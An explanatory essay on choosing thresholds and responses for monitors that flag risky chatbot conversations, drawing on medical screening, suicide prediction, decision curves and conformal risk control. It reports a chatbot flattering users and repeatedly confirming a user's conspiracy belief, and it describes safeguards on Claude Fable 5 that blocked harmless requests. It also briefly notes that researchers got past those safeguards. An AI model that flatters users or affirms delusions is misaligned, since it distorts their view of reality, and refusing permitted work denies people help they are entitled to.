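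A group estimate can also be wrong. If people pick up a chatbot's favourite words, the figures for human writing become outdated and the estimated share of AI-written text is too high. When a detector judges individuals, its errors can fall repeatedly on the same people. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on essays written by people for an English-language exam. On average, the detectors wrongly classified more than half of these essays as AI-written, but they made few such mistakes with essays by American schoolchildren.

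## Choosing a response for everyone, for a flagged group or for one case

If a conference learns that a tenth of its peer reviews are AI-written, it can act without knowing which ones. It could require every reviewer to declare any use of AI. It could also ask reviewers whose text scores high on a detector to confirm that they read the paper, which would take an honest reviewer a minute. But it can't fairly ban a reviewer without evidence about that person's own review.

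Deployers can likewise change the product for all users, apply a mild and reversible measure to everything a monitor flags, or act on one case.

A change for everyone, such as training a model to flatter users less, needs evidence that the problem is common enough to matter and that the change reduces it. The deployer doesn't have to know which conversations have the problem, so a wrong flag harms no particular user. Wrong flags can still mislead the deployer about how large the problem is, and any side effect of the change reaches every user.

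For a flagged group, the deployer might show a helpline number, pass the conversation to a more careful model or ask the user to confirm a risky step. The deployer needs evidence that the problem is more common in the group and that the measure helps. About 96% of the flags in the invented service are false, so the measure must also cause very little trouble when nothing is wrong and be easy for the user or the deployer to undo.

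Closing an account, or telling a user that she has become dependent on a chatbot, requires evidence about that user, usually from reading the conversation or asking her. If the decision is wrong, all the harm falls on her, and she may lose her work or her trust in the service. Calling the police or alerting a parent requires stronger evidence.

### Many people at small risk

Concentrating on the items with the highest scores often leaves most of a problem unaddressed. The British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose illustrated this with Down's syndrome in *Sick individuals and sick populations* (1985). Mothers aged 40 or over had about 20 times the risk of mothers under 30, but they accounted for only 1% of births and 13% of affected babies. Mothers under 30 each had a risk below one in 1,000, but they had half of the affected babies because they had 78% of all babies.

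Rose also pointed out that comparing individuals can hide the cause of a problem. If everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, studies comparing people with and without lung cancer would conclude that the disease was genetic, because only people's susceptibility would differ. Similarly, if a chatbot flatters all its users, comparing those who become dependent on it with those who don't may reveal loneliness or anxiety as risk factors, but not the flattery. The deployer has to compare different versions of the chatbot to detect the flattery's effect.

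Rose thought controlling causes across a whole population should come first, but he acknowledged that most people who take part gain nothing, since they would have stayed well anyway. Even a small risk to each of them can therefore outweigh the benefit. In a large trial of clofibrate, a drug that lowers cholesterol, the treatment seems to have killed more people than it saved, although its fatal complications affected only about one person in 1,000 each year. Rose therefore asked for stronger proof of safety when a measure adds something new, such as a drug, than when it removes a harmful exposure, such as smoking. By this reasoning, a deployer needs less proof of safety to train flattery out of a model than to add a warning to every conversation.

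### Comparing a general fix with a targeted one

Targeting also has advantages. Rose and his colleagues screened about 20,000 London civil servants, picked out some 1,500 smokers with other signs of heart or lung risk, and counselled half of them. Many gave up smoking, and Rose thought this was because they knew they had a special reason to stop. A measure aimed at people who need it can be more intensive and better suited to them than one designed for everybody.

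Suppose the invented chatbot service can retrain its model, which would prevent 30% of all harmful conversations. It can instead have the assistant handle flagged conversations more cautiously, which would prevent 40% of the flagged conversations that would have been harmful.

| | Retraining for everyone | Caution in flagged conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations reached | 1,000 | 900 |
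| Harmful conversations prevented | 300 | 360 |
| Harmless conversations affected | 999,000 | 19,980 |
| Harmless conversations affected per harm prevented | 3,330 | 56 |

Targeting wins here on both counts, mainly because the monitor catches 90% of the harm. In general, a targeted measure prevents more harm than a general one if

sensitivity × share of flagged harm prevented > share of all harm prevented by the general fix.

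With these figures, the monitor's sensitivity has to be above 75%. Worsening mood, for example, caught only 18% of violations. With a signal that weak, the cautious handling would prevent only about 7% of the harm, less than a general fix that prevented 10%.

Side effects can matter more than the amount of harm prevented. If retraining spoils one harmless conversation in 1,000, for example by making the model refuse a reasonable request, it will spoil 999 conversations to prevent 300 harmful ones. At the same rate, a measure applied only to flagged conversations would spoil about 20. Targeting is best when the monitor catches most of the problem and the measure is a nuisance to people who don't need it. A general fix is best when the monitor misses most of the problem, or when the fix improves the product for everyone.

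The deployer can also do both. If the monitor catches the same share of the harm that remains after retraining, the two measures together would prevent 552 of the 1,000 harmful conversations. Because retraining would make harm rarer, the share of flags that are correct would drop from 4.3% to 3.1%.

### Predicting suicide

Researchers have tested targeting more thoroughly in suicide prevention than in almost any other field. *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (Belsher et al., 2019) reviewed 64 models from studies with more than 14 million participants. Most models classified at least 80% of people correctly, but usually no more than 1% of their predictions that someone would die by suicide were correct.

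Since 2017, the REACH VET programme of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has used a model to score every patient of the VA health service each month and pick out the 0.1% at highest risk of suicide. Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk (2025), in *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET*, reconstructed the scores for five months of 2018. In an average month, 179 of about 6.3 million patients died by suicide within 30 days. The top tier held 6,276 patients, of whom an average of 3.4 died by suicide. Their risk was 19 times that of other patients, but only 0.054% of them died by suicide that month, and 98.1% of the suicides occurred outside the tier.

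Even a perfect model would have had a low positive predictive value, because the tier is much larger than the number of suicides. If every suicide had fallen inside the tier, only 2.8% of its members would have died. When Harris and colleagues counted suicide attempts as well as deaths, the positive predictive value rose to 5.2%, almost a hundred times the actual value for deaths alone. The higher figure is more relevant to a programme that also aims to prevent attempts, although 85.5% of attempts and deaths still occurred outside the tier.

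REACH VET uses the score to offer help. A coordinator at each facility tells clinicians which of their patients are in the tier. The clinicians review each patient's treatment, try to contact the patient and may suggest improvements, such as a safety plan that sets out what to do in a crisis. McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021) report in *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment* that, by the end of 2018, clinicians had tried to contact 86% of newly identified patients and had reached 71% of those they tried to contact.

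McCarthy and colleagues compared these patients with others just below the cut-off, and with similar patients from before the programme. Among top-tier patients without a recent safety plan, 16.8% got a new one within six months, up from 12.8% before the programme. Just below the cut-off, the share rose only from 5.2% to 5.6%. The programme was also associated with fewer psychiatric admissions and emergency visits and a 5% lower probability of a recorded suicide attempt. These results are encouraging but don't prove that the programme works, because patients were not randomly assigned and some trends already differed between the groups.

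Neither that study nor a larger one found fewer deaths. Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025), in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, followed patients for up to two years. At 12 months, their estimate of the programme's effect on suicide ranged from a 6% reduction to a 67% increase. They calculate that detecting a 10% difference would have required about 1.4 million patients, so the programme may still save some lives.

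Even if it had prevented every suicide in the tier during the month after each scoring, suicides among VA patients in those months would have fallen by only 1.9%. Rose's point about Down's syndrome applies even more strongly here.

Flagging a larger group can capture far more of the cases. Simon and colleagues scored visits to mental health specialists in *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits* (2018). The top-scoring 5% of visits accounted for 48% of suicide deaths and 43% of attempts. Within 90 days, 5.4% of the patients with these scores attempted suicide and 0.26% died by it. These were all mental health patients, so the model started with a more relevant population than the VA's. But part of the difference comes from flagging one in 20 rather than one in 1,000, which is practical only if the response takes few resources.

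Cheap help can be worthwhile even when almost every flag is wrong. *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* describes an economic analysis of American primary care, which found that a safety plan with follow-up phone calls would be cost-effective if as few as 0.07% of flagged patients would otherwise die by suicide, or 0.8% would attempt it. For a course of cognitive behavioural therapy, which costs more, the thresholds were 0.2% and 1.7%.

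The VA has since replaced the model these studies tested. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients* describes REACH VET 2.0, which uses 650 predictors and identifies cases better. According to *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025), the new version drops race and ethnicity and adds sexual trauma during military service and violence by a partner. The change followed criticism that the VA was overlooking women at risk. Even an offer of help can be unfair if the model leaves out dangers that some people face.

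### Offering help and refusing it

In its 2022 guideline on self-harm, England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) tells staff not to use risk tools to predict suicide or further self-harm, or to decide whom to treat or discharge. It also advises against sorting patients into low, medium and high risk. Instead, it says a mental health professional should assess the needs of everyone who has self-harmed, as early as possible. The guideline committee concluded that the tools predict poorly, and that rationing care by them could lead to distress and more self-harm.

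NICE and the VA seem to disagree because they are mostly concerned with different uses of a score. REACH VET adds help for people with high scores, while NICE is most worried about services that withhold help from people with low ones. The VA's figures show why a score can support the first use and not the second. Across all patients, the risk of suicide over the next month is about 2.85 per 100,000. It is about 54 per 100,000 in the top tier and 2.80 outside it, so a low score barely changes the estimate of a patient's risk.

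Suicide is so rare that 99.997% of all patients did not die by suicide that month. The percentage was the same among patients outside the top tier, so a low score can look more informative than it is.

Someone who gets an unnecessary phone call can decline the help, but a person wrongly turned away may come to serious harm, and the clinic may not find out because it is no longer seeing them. Even in the study of mental health visits, where the model did much better, a clinic that helped only the top 5% by predicted risk would have turned away about half of those who later died.

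The distinction is less clear when help is scarce. If a clinic has 50 therapy places for 500 patients, offering a place to one patient means refusing it to another. Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, point out that clinicians already make such choices by unaided judgement, and that a good model might make those choices more consistent. They also criticise NICE for relying on a review of only two studies. Their own review covers 167 models, but researchers had tested only 8% of them on new patients. Five predicted well in those tests, though nearly all the studies had serious weaknesses.

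This is a good argument for using a validated score to help decide who gets extra care first, provided everyone is assessed and can still ask for help, but it doesn't justify discharging people because they scored low. A chatbot deployer can apply the same rule. A flag for distress can prompt the assistant to mention a helpline sooner, but the assistant should give the helpline number to anyone who describes a crisis, whatever the monitor's score.

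NICE also objects that labels such as "high risk" imply that risk is fixed, when it changes. REACH VET partly avoids this problem by recalculating its scores every month. A deployer should likewise let flags on accounts expire, so that one bad week doesn't affect how the assistant treats someone a year later.

### Flags for reliance and distress

Two AI companies have published rates for signs of reliance and distress among their users. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives these estimates:

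| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |

For suicide, the share of users includes only those who show explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. OpenAI wrote detailed guides to each problem and had outside mental health experts review them. Its guide to emotional reliance distinguishes healthy use from signs of an exclusive attachment that interferes with a person's relationships, wellbeing or obligations.

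ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% was about 1.2 million people. OpenAI warns that small differences in how it measures such rare events can change the figures a lot, but the number is large enough to justify work on the problem even if the estimate is somewhat wrong. If its system wrongly flagged one user in 1,000 each week, those errors would make up two-thirds of the users it flagged for attachment.

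That uncertainty matters much less for changing the model for everyone than for deciding what to do about one of those users. OpenAI mostly changed the model, training ChatGPT to encourage contact with other people, avoid affirming delusions and direct users to crisis services. It also added reminders to take breaks in long sessions. For a flagged group, it passed some sensitive conversations to safer models.

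OpenAI estimates that responses falling short of its guide to emotional reliance became about 80% less common in live traffic. In 507 difficult conversations, clinicians found 42% fewer undesired responses from the new model than from the older GPT-4o. Comparing model versions can reveal a fault that affects every user, which comparing users can't. But these figures measure the models' responses, not whether people became less dependent. The clinicians also agreed on whether a response was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time. Their ratings can still be used to compare two models over hundreds of responses, but they would be a poor basis for a decision about one person.

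Sharma and colleagues studied disempowerment in a week of Claude conversations from December 2025, using two models. A small model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and kept almost 90% of those with moderate or severe signs of a problem. A stronger model then rated the remaining conversations from "none" to "severe". More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. That is accurate enough for studying broad patterns, but a rating of "severe" counts as within one level when a human chose "moderate", so the figure doesn't show that the model can pick out individual severe cases.

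Severe potential to distort the user's view of reality appeared in 0.076% of conversations, and about one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all traffic.

A deployer could therefore target topics instead of people. For example, when someone asks what to text a partner, the assistant could ask what the user wants to say before writing the message. The assistant doesn't have to judge whether the user is dependent or vulnerable, and the question does little harm in the 92% of such conversations that don't have the problem.

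The study also supports a change for everyone. The assistant most often risked distorting users' view of reality by flattering them and agreeing with what they already believed. In some severe cases, it repeatedly confirmed a user's belief that a conspiracy was targeting them. Training a model to stop doing this would help people whom no monitor flags. User ratings won't necessarily lead a company to make this change, because in a separate set of rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential got more approval than average.

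Neither company's figures would justify restricting someone's account because of a reliance flag. Suppose a user writes that she can't get through the day without the chatbot. She may be joking, or she may be disabled and use it to read her mail. If she is dependent, suddenly cutting her off could make things worse. The assistant can ask how she is and encourage other sources of support, which would be reasonable whether or not the flag is right. If she says that she plans to hurt herself, the assistant should respond to that, whatever her reliance score.

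### Age prediction and correcting mistakes

ChatGPT's age prediction applies content restrictions to a flagged group on a very large scale. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a model that estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18, based on the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, the times of day when the user is active and patterns of use. If the model estimates that the user may be under 18, or if there is too little information for a confident estimate, ChatGPT limits content such as graphic violence and sexual or romantic role play.

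Teenagers are much more common than the harms discussed so far, so a larger share of the flags should be correct, but the number of mistakes can still be large. Suppose a service has 100 million users, 10% of them under 18, and the model flags 90% of these teenagers and 5% of adults. It would flag 9 million teenagers and 4.5 million adults, so one flag in three would be wrong. These figures are invented, and OpenAI's announcement doesn't give error rates.

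A content restriction is tolerable at such a rate only if adults can get it lifted. OpenAI lets them prove their age to Persona, an outside company, with a selfie or an identity document. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, Persona deletes the image within seven days, and OpenAI stops predicting a user's age once they have verified it.

This makes the measure reversible, but the harm of a wrong flag includes the burden of correcting it. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that adults have found themselves in the teenage version, and that many object less to the extra step than to handing over more personal data because a chatbot misjudged them. Some will put up with the restrictions instead, so a deployer who counts only successful corrections will underestimate how many adults the model misjudged.

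Corrections also reveal only adults wrongly placed in the teenage version, because a 15-year-old in the adult version usually has no reason to complain. If the deployer responds to complaints alone, it will keep making the model more lenient and miss more teenagers. It needs a separate estimate of how many teenagers the model misses, for example from a sample of users whose ages it knows.

### When mild measures add up

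Even mild measures can do serious harm in total when they are imposed on enough people. Users get the interruptions from every monitor, though each monitor's designers see only their own. Suppose a service runs ten monitors, each of which wrongly flags 2% of harmless conversations and triggers a brief warning. If their errors are independent, 18% of harmless conversations will get at least one warning, and nearly everyone who has 30 conversations a month will see one. People then learn to ignore warnings, including the few that matter. *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* raises the same concern about doctors, who may stop paying attention to alerts that are nearly always false.

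A deployer can test whether a safety measure makes ordinary conversations worse. OpenAI did this for "safety summaries", which help ChatGPT recognise danger that becomes clear only over time. In internal tests, people had no meaningful preference between everyday responses produced with the summaries and those produced without them. This is good evidence that people who don't need a safety measure can fail to notice it. It would be weaker evidence about a visible warning, or about a restriction that has no effect on most people but badly affects a few. Preferences are also an imperfect guide to what is good for users, since Sharma and colleagues found that potentially disempowering conversations received high ratings.

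Testing each measure separately doesn't fully answer the objection, because ten measures that are harmless individually may irritate users together. The deployer should also count how many measures each user gets from all its monitors, set a limit for the milder ones, and drop those that don't help. The objection is much weaker against changes that fix a fault in the model. A model that stops flattering its users doesn't interrupt anyone and may make several of the warnings unnecessary.

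## Setting the threshold for each action

A deployer should be much surer before suspending a user than before showing her a warning. How much surer depends on the harm and benefit of each action.

### When an action does more good than harm

Write *p* for the probability that a conversation is harmful, *B* for the benefit of acting on a harmful conversation and *C* for the harm of acting on a harmless one. On average, acting gains *p* × *B* and loses (1 − *p*) × *C*. The gain is at least as large as the loss when

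*p* ≥ *C* / (*B* + *C*).

The American doctors Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out this rule for treating patients whose diagnosis is uncertain, as Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues explain in *The threshold model revisited* (2018).

Suppose that in the invented service an unnecessary warning does 1 unit of harm, and a warning in a harmful conversation does 50 units of good. The cut-off for warning is then 1/51, or about 2%. Since 4.3% of flagged conversations are harmful, warning every flagged user does more good than harm. Suspending their accounts as well might do another 50 units of good if the conversation is harmful, but 20 units of harm if it isn't. The cut-off for suspension is 20/70, or about 29%, far above 4.3%. Over a month, warnings in all 20,880 flagged conversations would do 45,000 units of good and 19,980 of harm. Suspensions would add another 45,000 units of good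 and 399,600 of harm.

*B* includes only the harm that the action prevents, so a less effective action needs a higher cut-off. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a heart drug that has a serious side effect, such as a stroke, in 1% of the people who take it. If the drug prevents 10% of heart attacks, and a heart attack is as bad as the side effect, only people with a heart attack risk of at least 10% should take it. If it prevents 20%, the cut-off drops to 5%. If the chatbot's warning did only 10 units of good, its cut-off would be 9%, and the monitor's flags wouldn't justify the warning.

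The figure of 4.3% is an average, but the rule applies to each conversation's own probability. Suppose the monitor's scores are calibrated and divide the flags into three groups:

| Score | Flags | Harmful | Share harmful | Justified action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 600 | 300 | 50% | Warning and suspension |
| Medium | 4,280 | 400 | 9.3% | Warning |
| Low | 16,000 | 200 | 1.3% | None |

Warnings in the low-scoring group do 10,000 units of good and 15,800 of harm. Warning everyone is still better than warning no one, with a monthly gain of 25,020 units, but not warning the low-scoring group raises that gain to 30,820. Suspension is justified only in the highest-scoring group, so a monitor needs a separate threshold for each action.

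Half of the 600 suspensions would still be mistakes. A deployer who finds that intolerable may think a wrongful suspension does more than 20 units of harm, or may not accept that a benefit in one case can make up for harm to an innocent person in another. The second objection is strongest for the most serious actions, such as reporting a user to the police, for which OpenAI has separate criteria.

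The deployer can also look for more evidence before acting. Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) gives doctors a lower cut-off for ordering another test and a higher one for treating without it. A deployer can likewise set two cut-offs on a monitor's risk score, running a second check on cases between them and acting without one on cases above the higher.

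### Comparing the monitor with acting on everyone or no one

In *Decision curve analysis* (2006), Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin proposed a way to judge whether a prediction is useful for a particular decision. For a cut-off *t*,

net benefit = TP/*N* − (FP/*N*) × *t*/(1 − *t*).

Here *N* is the number of conversations, TP (true positives) is the number of harmful ones the deployer acts on, and FP (false positives) is the number of harmless ones it acts on. The factor *t*/(1 − *t*) equals *C*/*B*. At the cut-off for warnings, it is 1/50, so 50 unnecessary warnings cancel out the benefit of one useful warning.

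To draw a decision curve, an analyst picks a cut-off, treats every item at or above it as positive, calculates the net benefit and repeats this for a range of cut-offs. The analyst then does the same for acting on every item. Acting on no items always has a net benefit of zero.

The next table shows the results for the invented monitor's flags, with each result multiplied by 1,000,000. A value of 500 means the action does as much good as catching 500 harmful conversations a month with no false positives.

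| Action and cut-off | Acting on flags | Acting on everyone | Acting on no one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpline number at the foot of the page, 0.005% | 899 | 950 | 0 |
| Warning, 2% | 500 | −18,980 | 0 |
| Suspension, 29% | −7,092 | −398,600 | 0 |

Acting on this monitor's flags is the best of the three policies for cut-offs between 0.01%, the share of unflagged conversations that are harmful, and 4.3%, the share of flagged conversations that are harmful. Below 0.01%, even an unflagged conversation is risky enough to justify the action, and above 4.3%, the average flagged one isn't. Raising the score threshold makes the monitor useful for stronger actions. For example, suspending only the 600 highest-scoring accounts would have a net benefit of 180.

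People can agree that a monitor is useful without agreeing on an exact cut-off. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008) studied 740 men whose doctors had recommended a prostate biopsy after a blood test. About a quarter had cancer. If the cut-off for doing a biopsy was any cancer risk above about 10%, using a statistical model to choose whom to biopsy was better than biopsying all of them. The researchers estimated that most men's cut-offs would lie between 10% and 40%, since a man who insisted on a 50% risk would be treating an unnecessary biopsy as equally bad as a missed cancer. Using the model was the best policy across that whole range.

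The deployer has to work out a reasonable range of cut-offs from the harms, then use the curve to check whether the monitor is useful within that range. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg call it a "frequent and fundamental misunderstanding" to choose the cut-off from the curve itself.

The deployer should also calculate the curve on data that wasn't used to build the monitor. Vickers and colleagues point out that a model built from 20 columns of random numbers for 500 patients will typically have an AUROC of about 0.70 on those same patients, although it can't predict anything.

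### Why the area under the ROC curve can't choose a threshold

Because the AUROC covers many false-positive rates that a deployer would never accept, a monitor with a larger area can be worse in use.

Suppose one monitor catches 60% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones, while another catches 95% and wrongly flags 5%. Both give only a yes or a no, so their AUROCs are 0.80 and 0.95. In the invented service, warnings based on the first monitor would have a net benefit of 580 harmful conversations a month, compared with −49 for the second. The second monitor catches 350 more harmful conversations but produces almost 49,000 more unnecessary warnings.

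*Does the evaluation stand up to evaluation?* (2023) explains that the slope of the ROC curve matters, not the area under it. Lowering the threshold catches more harm but adds false flags. With *b* for the base rate, it is worth doing as long as

extra sensitivity / extra false-positive rate ≥ (*C*/*B*) × (1 − *b*)/*b*.

In the invented service, the right-hand side is about 20 for a warning and 400 for a suspension. If lowering the threshold adds 0.1 percentage points to the false-positive rate, it must catch at least another 2% of all harmful conversations to justify the extra warnings, and at least another 40% to justify the extra suspensions. The two actions therefore need different thresholds, which are different points on the same curve, and the area under the curve can't be used to find either one.

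The AUROC also doesn't measure calibration. Dividing every score by ten leaves it unchanged, because the items stay in the same order. But a conversation with a 40% chance of being harmful would then have a score of 4% and would not be suspended.

Accuracy, the share of items that a monitor classifies correctly, has a different fault because it counts a false flag and a missed case as equally bad, which implies a cut-off of 50%. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) treats accuracy as a special case of net benefit. The invented monitor is 98.0% accurate, while a monitor that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate.

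### Thresholds set by the number of reviewers

A deployer may instead raise the threshold until its reviewers can keep up. If they can read 5,000 conversations a month, they could cover the 4,880 flags in the top two groups. This assigns scarce staff to the riskiest conversations, but it bases the threshold on the size of the team rather than on how bad the harm is.

Nobody reads the 16,000 low-scoring flagged conversations, 200 of which are harmful. Reviewers would have to read, on average, 79 harmless conversations for each harmful one they found. By skipping them all, the deployer is acting as if finding one harmful conversation were not worth reading 79 harmless ones, although perhaps nobody decided that.

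*Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (2022) offers a way to measure the loss, by calculating the net benefit of using one threshold when the trade-off between errors implies another. Suppose the deployer thinks that finding one harmful conversation is worth 200 unnecessary reads, which implies a cut-off of 0.5%. Stopping at 4,880 flags then gives up a net benefit of 121 harmful conversations a month (200 − 15,800/200). This loss is a reason to hire more reviewers, but a deployer who checks only whether the queue is empty will miss it.

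A threshold tied to staffing can also hide an increase in harm. If the number of harmful conversations doubled, the top two groups would grow to 5,580 flags, and the deployer would have to raise the threshold to get back to 5,000. The reviewers' workload would hardly change, but up to about 100 harmful conversations that the old threshold would have caught would go unread.

### Choosing a threshold to meet a promised error rate

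Some deployers would rather promise a maximum error rate than estimate harm numerically. For example, a company might promise to interrupt no more than 5% of safe answers. *Conformal Risk Control* (Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2022) introduces a method for choosing a threshold that keeps the error rate within such a limit on average.

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, applied it to monitors that score an answer repeatedly while a model is writing it. A low score means the answer looks unsafe, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time a score falls below the threshold. To limit false alarms to 5%, a deployer would proceed as follows:

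1. Collect answers from the traffic in which the monitor will work, label them and keep the safe ones. Suppose there are 999.
2. Find the lowest score that each answer received at any point. This score determines whether the answer would set off an alarm.
3. Choose the highest threshold at which no more than 49 of the 999 would do so.
4. Use that threshold, unchanged, on new answers.

In general, with *n* safe answers, the threshold must satisfy

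*n*/(*n* + 1) × observed false-alarm rate + 1/(*n* + 1) ≤ promised rate.

The second term counts the next answer as a false alarm. With 49 alarms among 999 answers, the left-hand side is exactly 5%. The method works because a new safe answer, if it comes from the same source as the others, is equally likely to take any place when all 1,000 are ranked by score, so it has a 5% chance of being among the lowest 50. A long answer has many chances to set off an alarm, and using each answer's lowest score accounts for this.

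Schirmer and colleagues tested the method on mathematics and on harmful content. For mathematics, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral-7B solved problems step by step, and a separate model trained to check mathematical reasoning scored each step. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 90% of the problems right, and Mistral-7B got 26%. For harmful content, Llama Guard, a general safety classifier, scored a set of conversations in which people had tried to make a model misbehave. A small model trained specifically on FineHarm, a collection of single exchanges, scored the exchanges in that collection.

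The method kept false alarms within the guaranteed rate in both settings. In mathematics, alarms on wrong solutions came roughly halfway through the solution. A more complex method, which trains a separate estimator for each step, tended to catch more wrong solutions, but much later. One version also exceeded the guaranteed false-alarm rate at the 5% and 10% levels on Mistral's solutions.

A monitor can meet this guarantee without catching much harm. The tested monitor caught almost all the harmful exchanges in FineHarm, but less than 80% of those in the other set, where its scores came from the general classifier. Schirmer and colleagues also successfully used the method to limit missed cases, but strict limits caused many false alarms.

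The promise also does not limit the share of flags that are wrong. In the invented service, even if a monitor with a 5% false-positive rate caught every harmful conversation, only 2% of its flags would be correct.

The original method requires that the error can only increase, or only decrease, as the threshold rises. The false-alarm rate meets this condition, but the share of flags that are wrong may not. For example, if violent fiction gets the highest scores, raising the threshold can increase the share of false flags. *Conformal Risk Control* shows that without the condition, the true error can exceed the promised limit by almost any amount. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the guarantee to some of these errors, provided the choice of threshold is stable, which roughly means that one more labelled case would barely change the resulting error.

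### An average guarantee can fail a particular group

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the guaranteed rate is an average over new cases and over possible calibration sets (the labelled cases used to choose the threshold). A deployer has only one calibration set, so the actual false-alarm rate can differ from the guaranteed one. If the set contains 999 safe answers and the guaranteed rate is 5%, the actual rate will usually be between about 3.7% and 6.4%, and above 5% about half the time. Schirmer and colleagues also tested a stricter version that meets the guaranteed rate for all but a chosen share of calibration sets, such as one in 20. It catches fewer bad answers and usually needs more labels.

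The average over new cases matters more to users, because a monitor can meet its guarantee overall and still flag speakers of one language far too often. Vladimir Vovk in 2012, and Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman in 2014, proved that without assumptions about the data, no method can extend the guarantee to every kind of conversation and still give useful predictions. Conversations vary in so many ways that almost every new one is of a kind missing from the calibration set. In 2021, Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues showed that requiring the guarantee only for groups above a certain size barely helps.

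A deployer can still make the promise for a few groups named in advance, for example by calibrating a threshold for each language. Each group needs its own labels, with at least 19 safe examples for a promise of 5% and at least 249 for 0.4%. With only these minimum numbers, the threshold would have to be set so that none of the safe examples triggers an alarm. Separate thresholds won't help a crime novelist whose work repeatedly sets off the monitor if there is no group for her.

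All of these guarantees also assume that new cases resemble the calibration set. They can fail when the deployer launches a new product or when people learn to word requests to get a safe score.

### Answering, warning, declining or handing over

An uncertainty flag can lead to several responses, so it needs several cut-offs. Suppose a physician asks a chatbot whether two drugs interact, and a monitor estimates the chance that the chatbot's answer is wrong. The harms might be:

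| Response | Harm if the answer is right | Harm if the answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer plainly | 0 | 100 |
| Answer with a warning | 2 | 60 |
| Hand over to a pharmacist | 15 | 15 |
| Decline to answer | 30 | 30 |

The chatbot should answer plainly if the chance of error is below about 5%, add a warning between 5% and 22%, and hand the question to a pharmacist above that. If no pharmacist is available, it should answer with a warning up to 48% and decline above that. An error about a film's release date does so little harm that the chatbot should almost always answer.

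These cut-offs are useful only if the monitor can separate right answers from wrong ones. One well-known approach is semantic entropy, which Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2024. The model answers the same question several times, and a program groups the answers by meaning. If ten answers all say, in different words, that the drugs don't interact, the entropy is zero. If five say the drugs interact and five say they don't, the entropy is one bit, a sign that the model may be guessing. The method requires several answers to each question and misses errors the model makes consistently.

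A monitor can instead use the probability that the model gave each token (a word or part of a word) as it wrote, which takes less compute. Schirmer and colleagues tested this on Mistral's math solutions, scoring each step by its least probable token. When they allowed false alarms on about 30% of correct solutions, this signal caught around half of the wrong ones, while the separate checking model caught more than 90%.

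Mistral solved 26% of the problems, so 1,000 solutions would include 260 correct ones, of which 182 would pass at that false-alarm rate. With the cheap signal, 370 wrong solutions would pass too, and only a third of the unflagged solutions would be correct. With the checking model, at most 74 wrong ones would pass, and at least 71% of the unflagged solutions would be correct. Running the checking model costs more, but without it, a deployer has little reason to let a chatbot answer plainly just because its answer wasn't flagged.

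### The safety margin on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic chose very low thresholds for Claude Fable 5, a model with strong hacking and biology skills. When Anthropic released it in June 2026, classifiers passed flagged requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and told the user. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. According to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company blocked almost all biology queries at launch because misuse could be catastrophic and waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

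Weighing the harm of a missed threat against the harm of a false flag can support a very low threshold. If helping someone make a biological weapon is a million times as bad as sending a harmless question to a weaker model, the threshold is a probability of about one in a million. A false flag does less harm if the question is passed to Opus 4.8 than if it is refused, which justifies a lower threshold for passing it on than for refusing it.

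The safeguards still caught many harmless requests. Anthropic reported that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, but that average includes many people who never ask about biology or security. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered the switch to the weaker model. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93% to 56% when testers counted refusals as failures. Anthropic said it also still blocked a large fraction of low-risk cybersecurity requests that could serve either attack or defence, such as scanning public systems.

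Anthropic tightened the safeguards further after Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and the US government imposed export controls on the model. It found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, so blocking these requests probably prevented little harm. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the researchers' technique more than 99% of the time but also flags harmless coding and debugging more often. The main benefit may have been satisfying the government, which lifted the controls on June 30.

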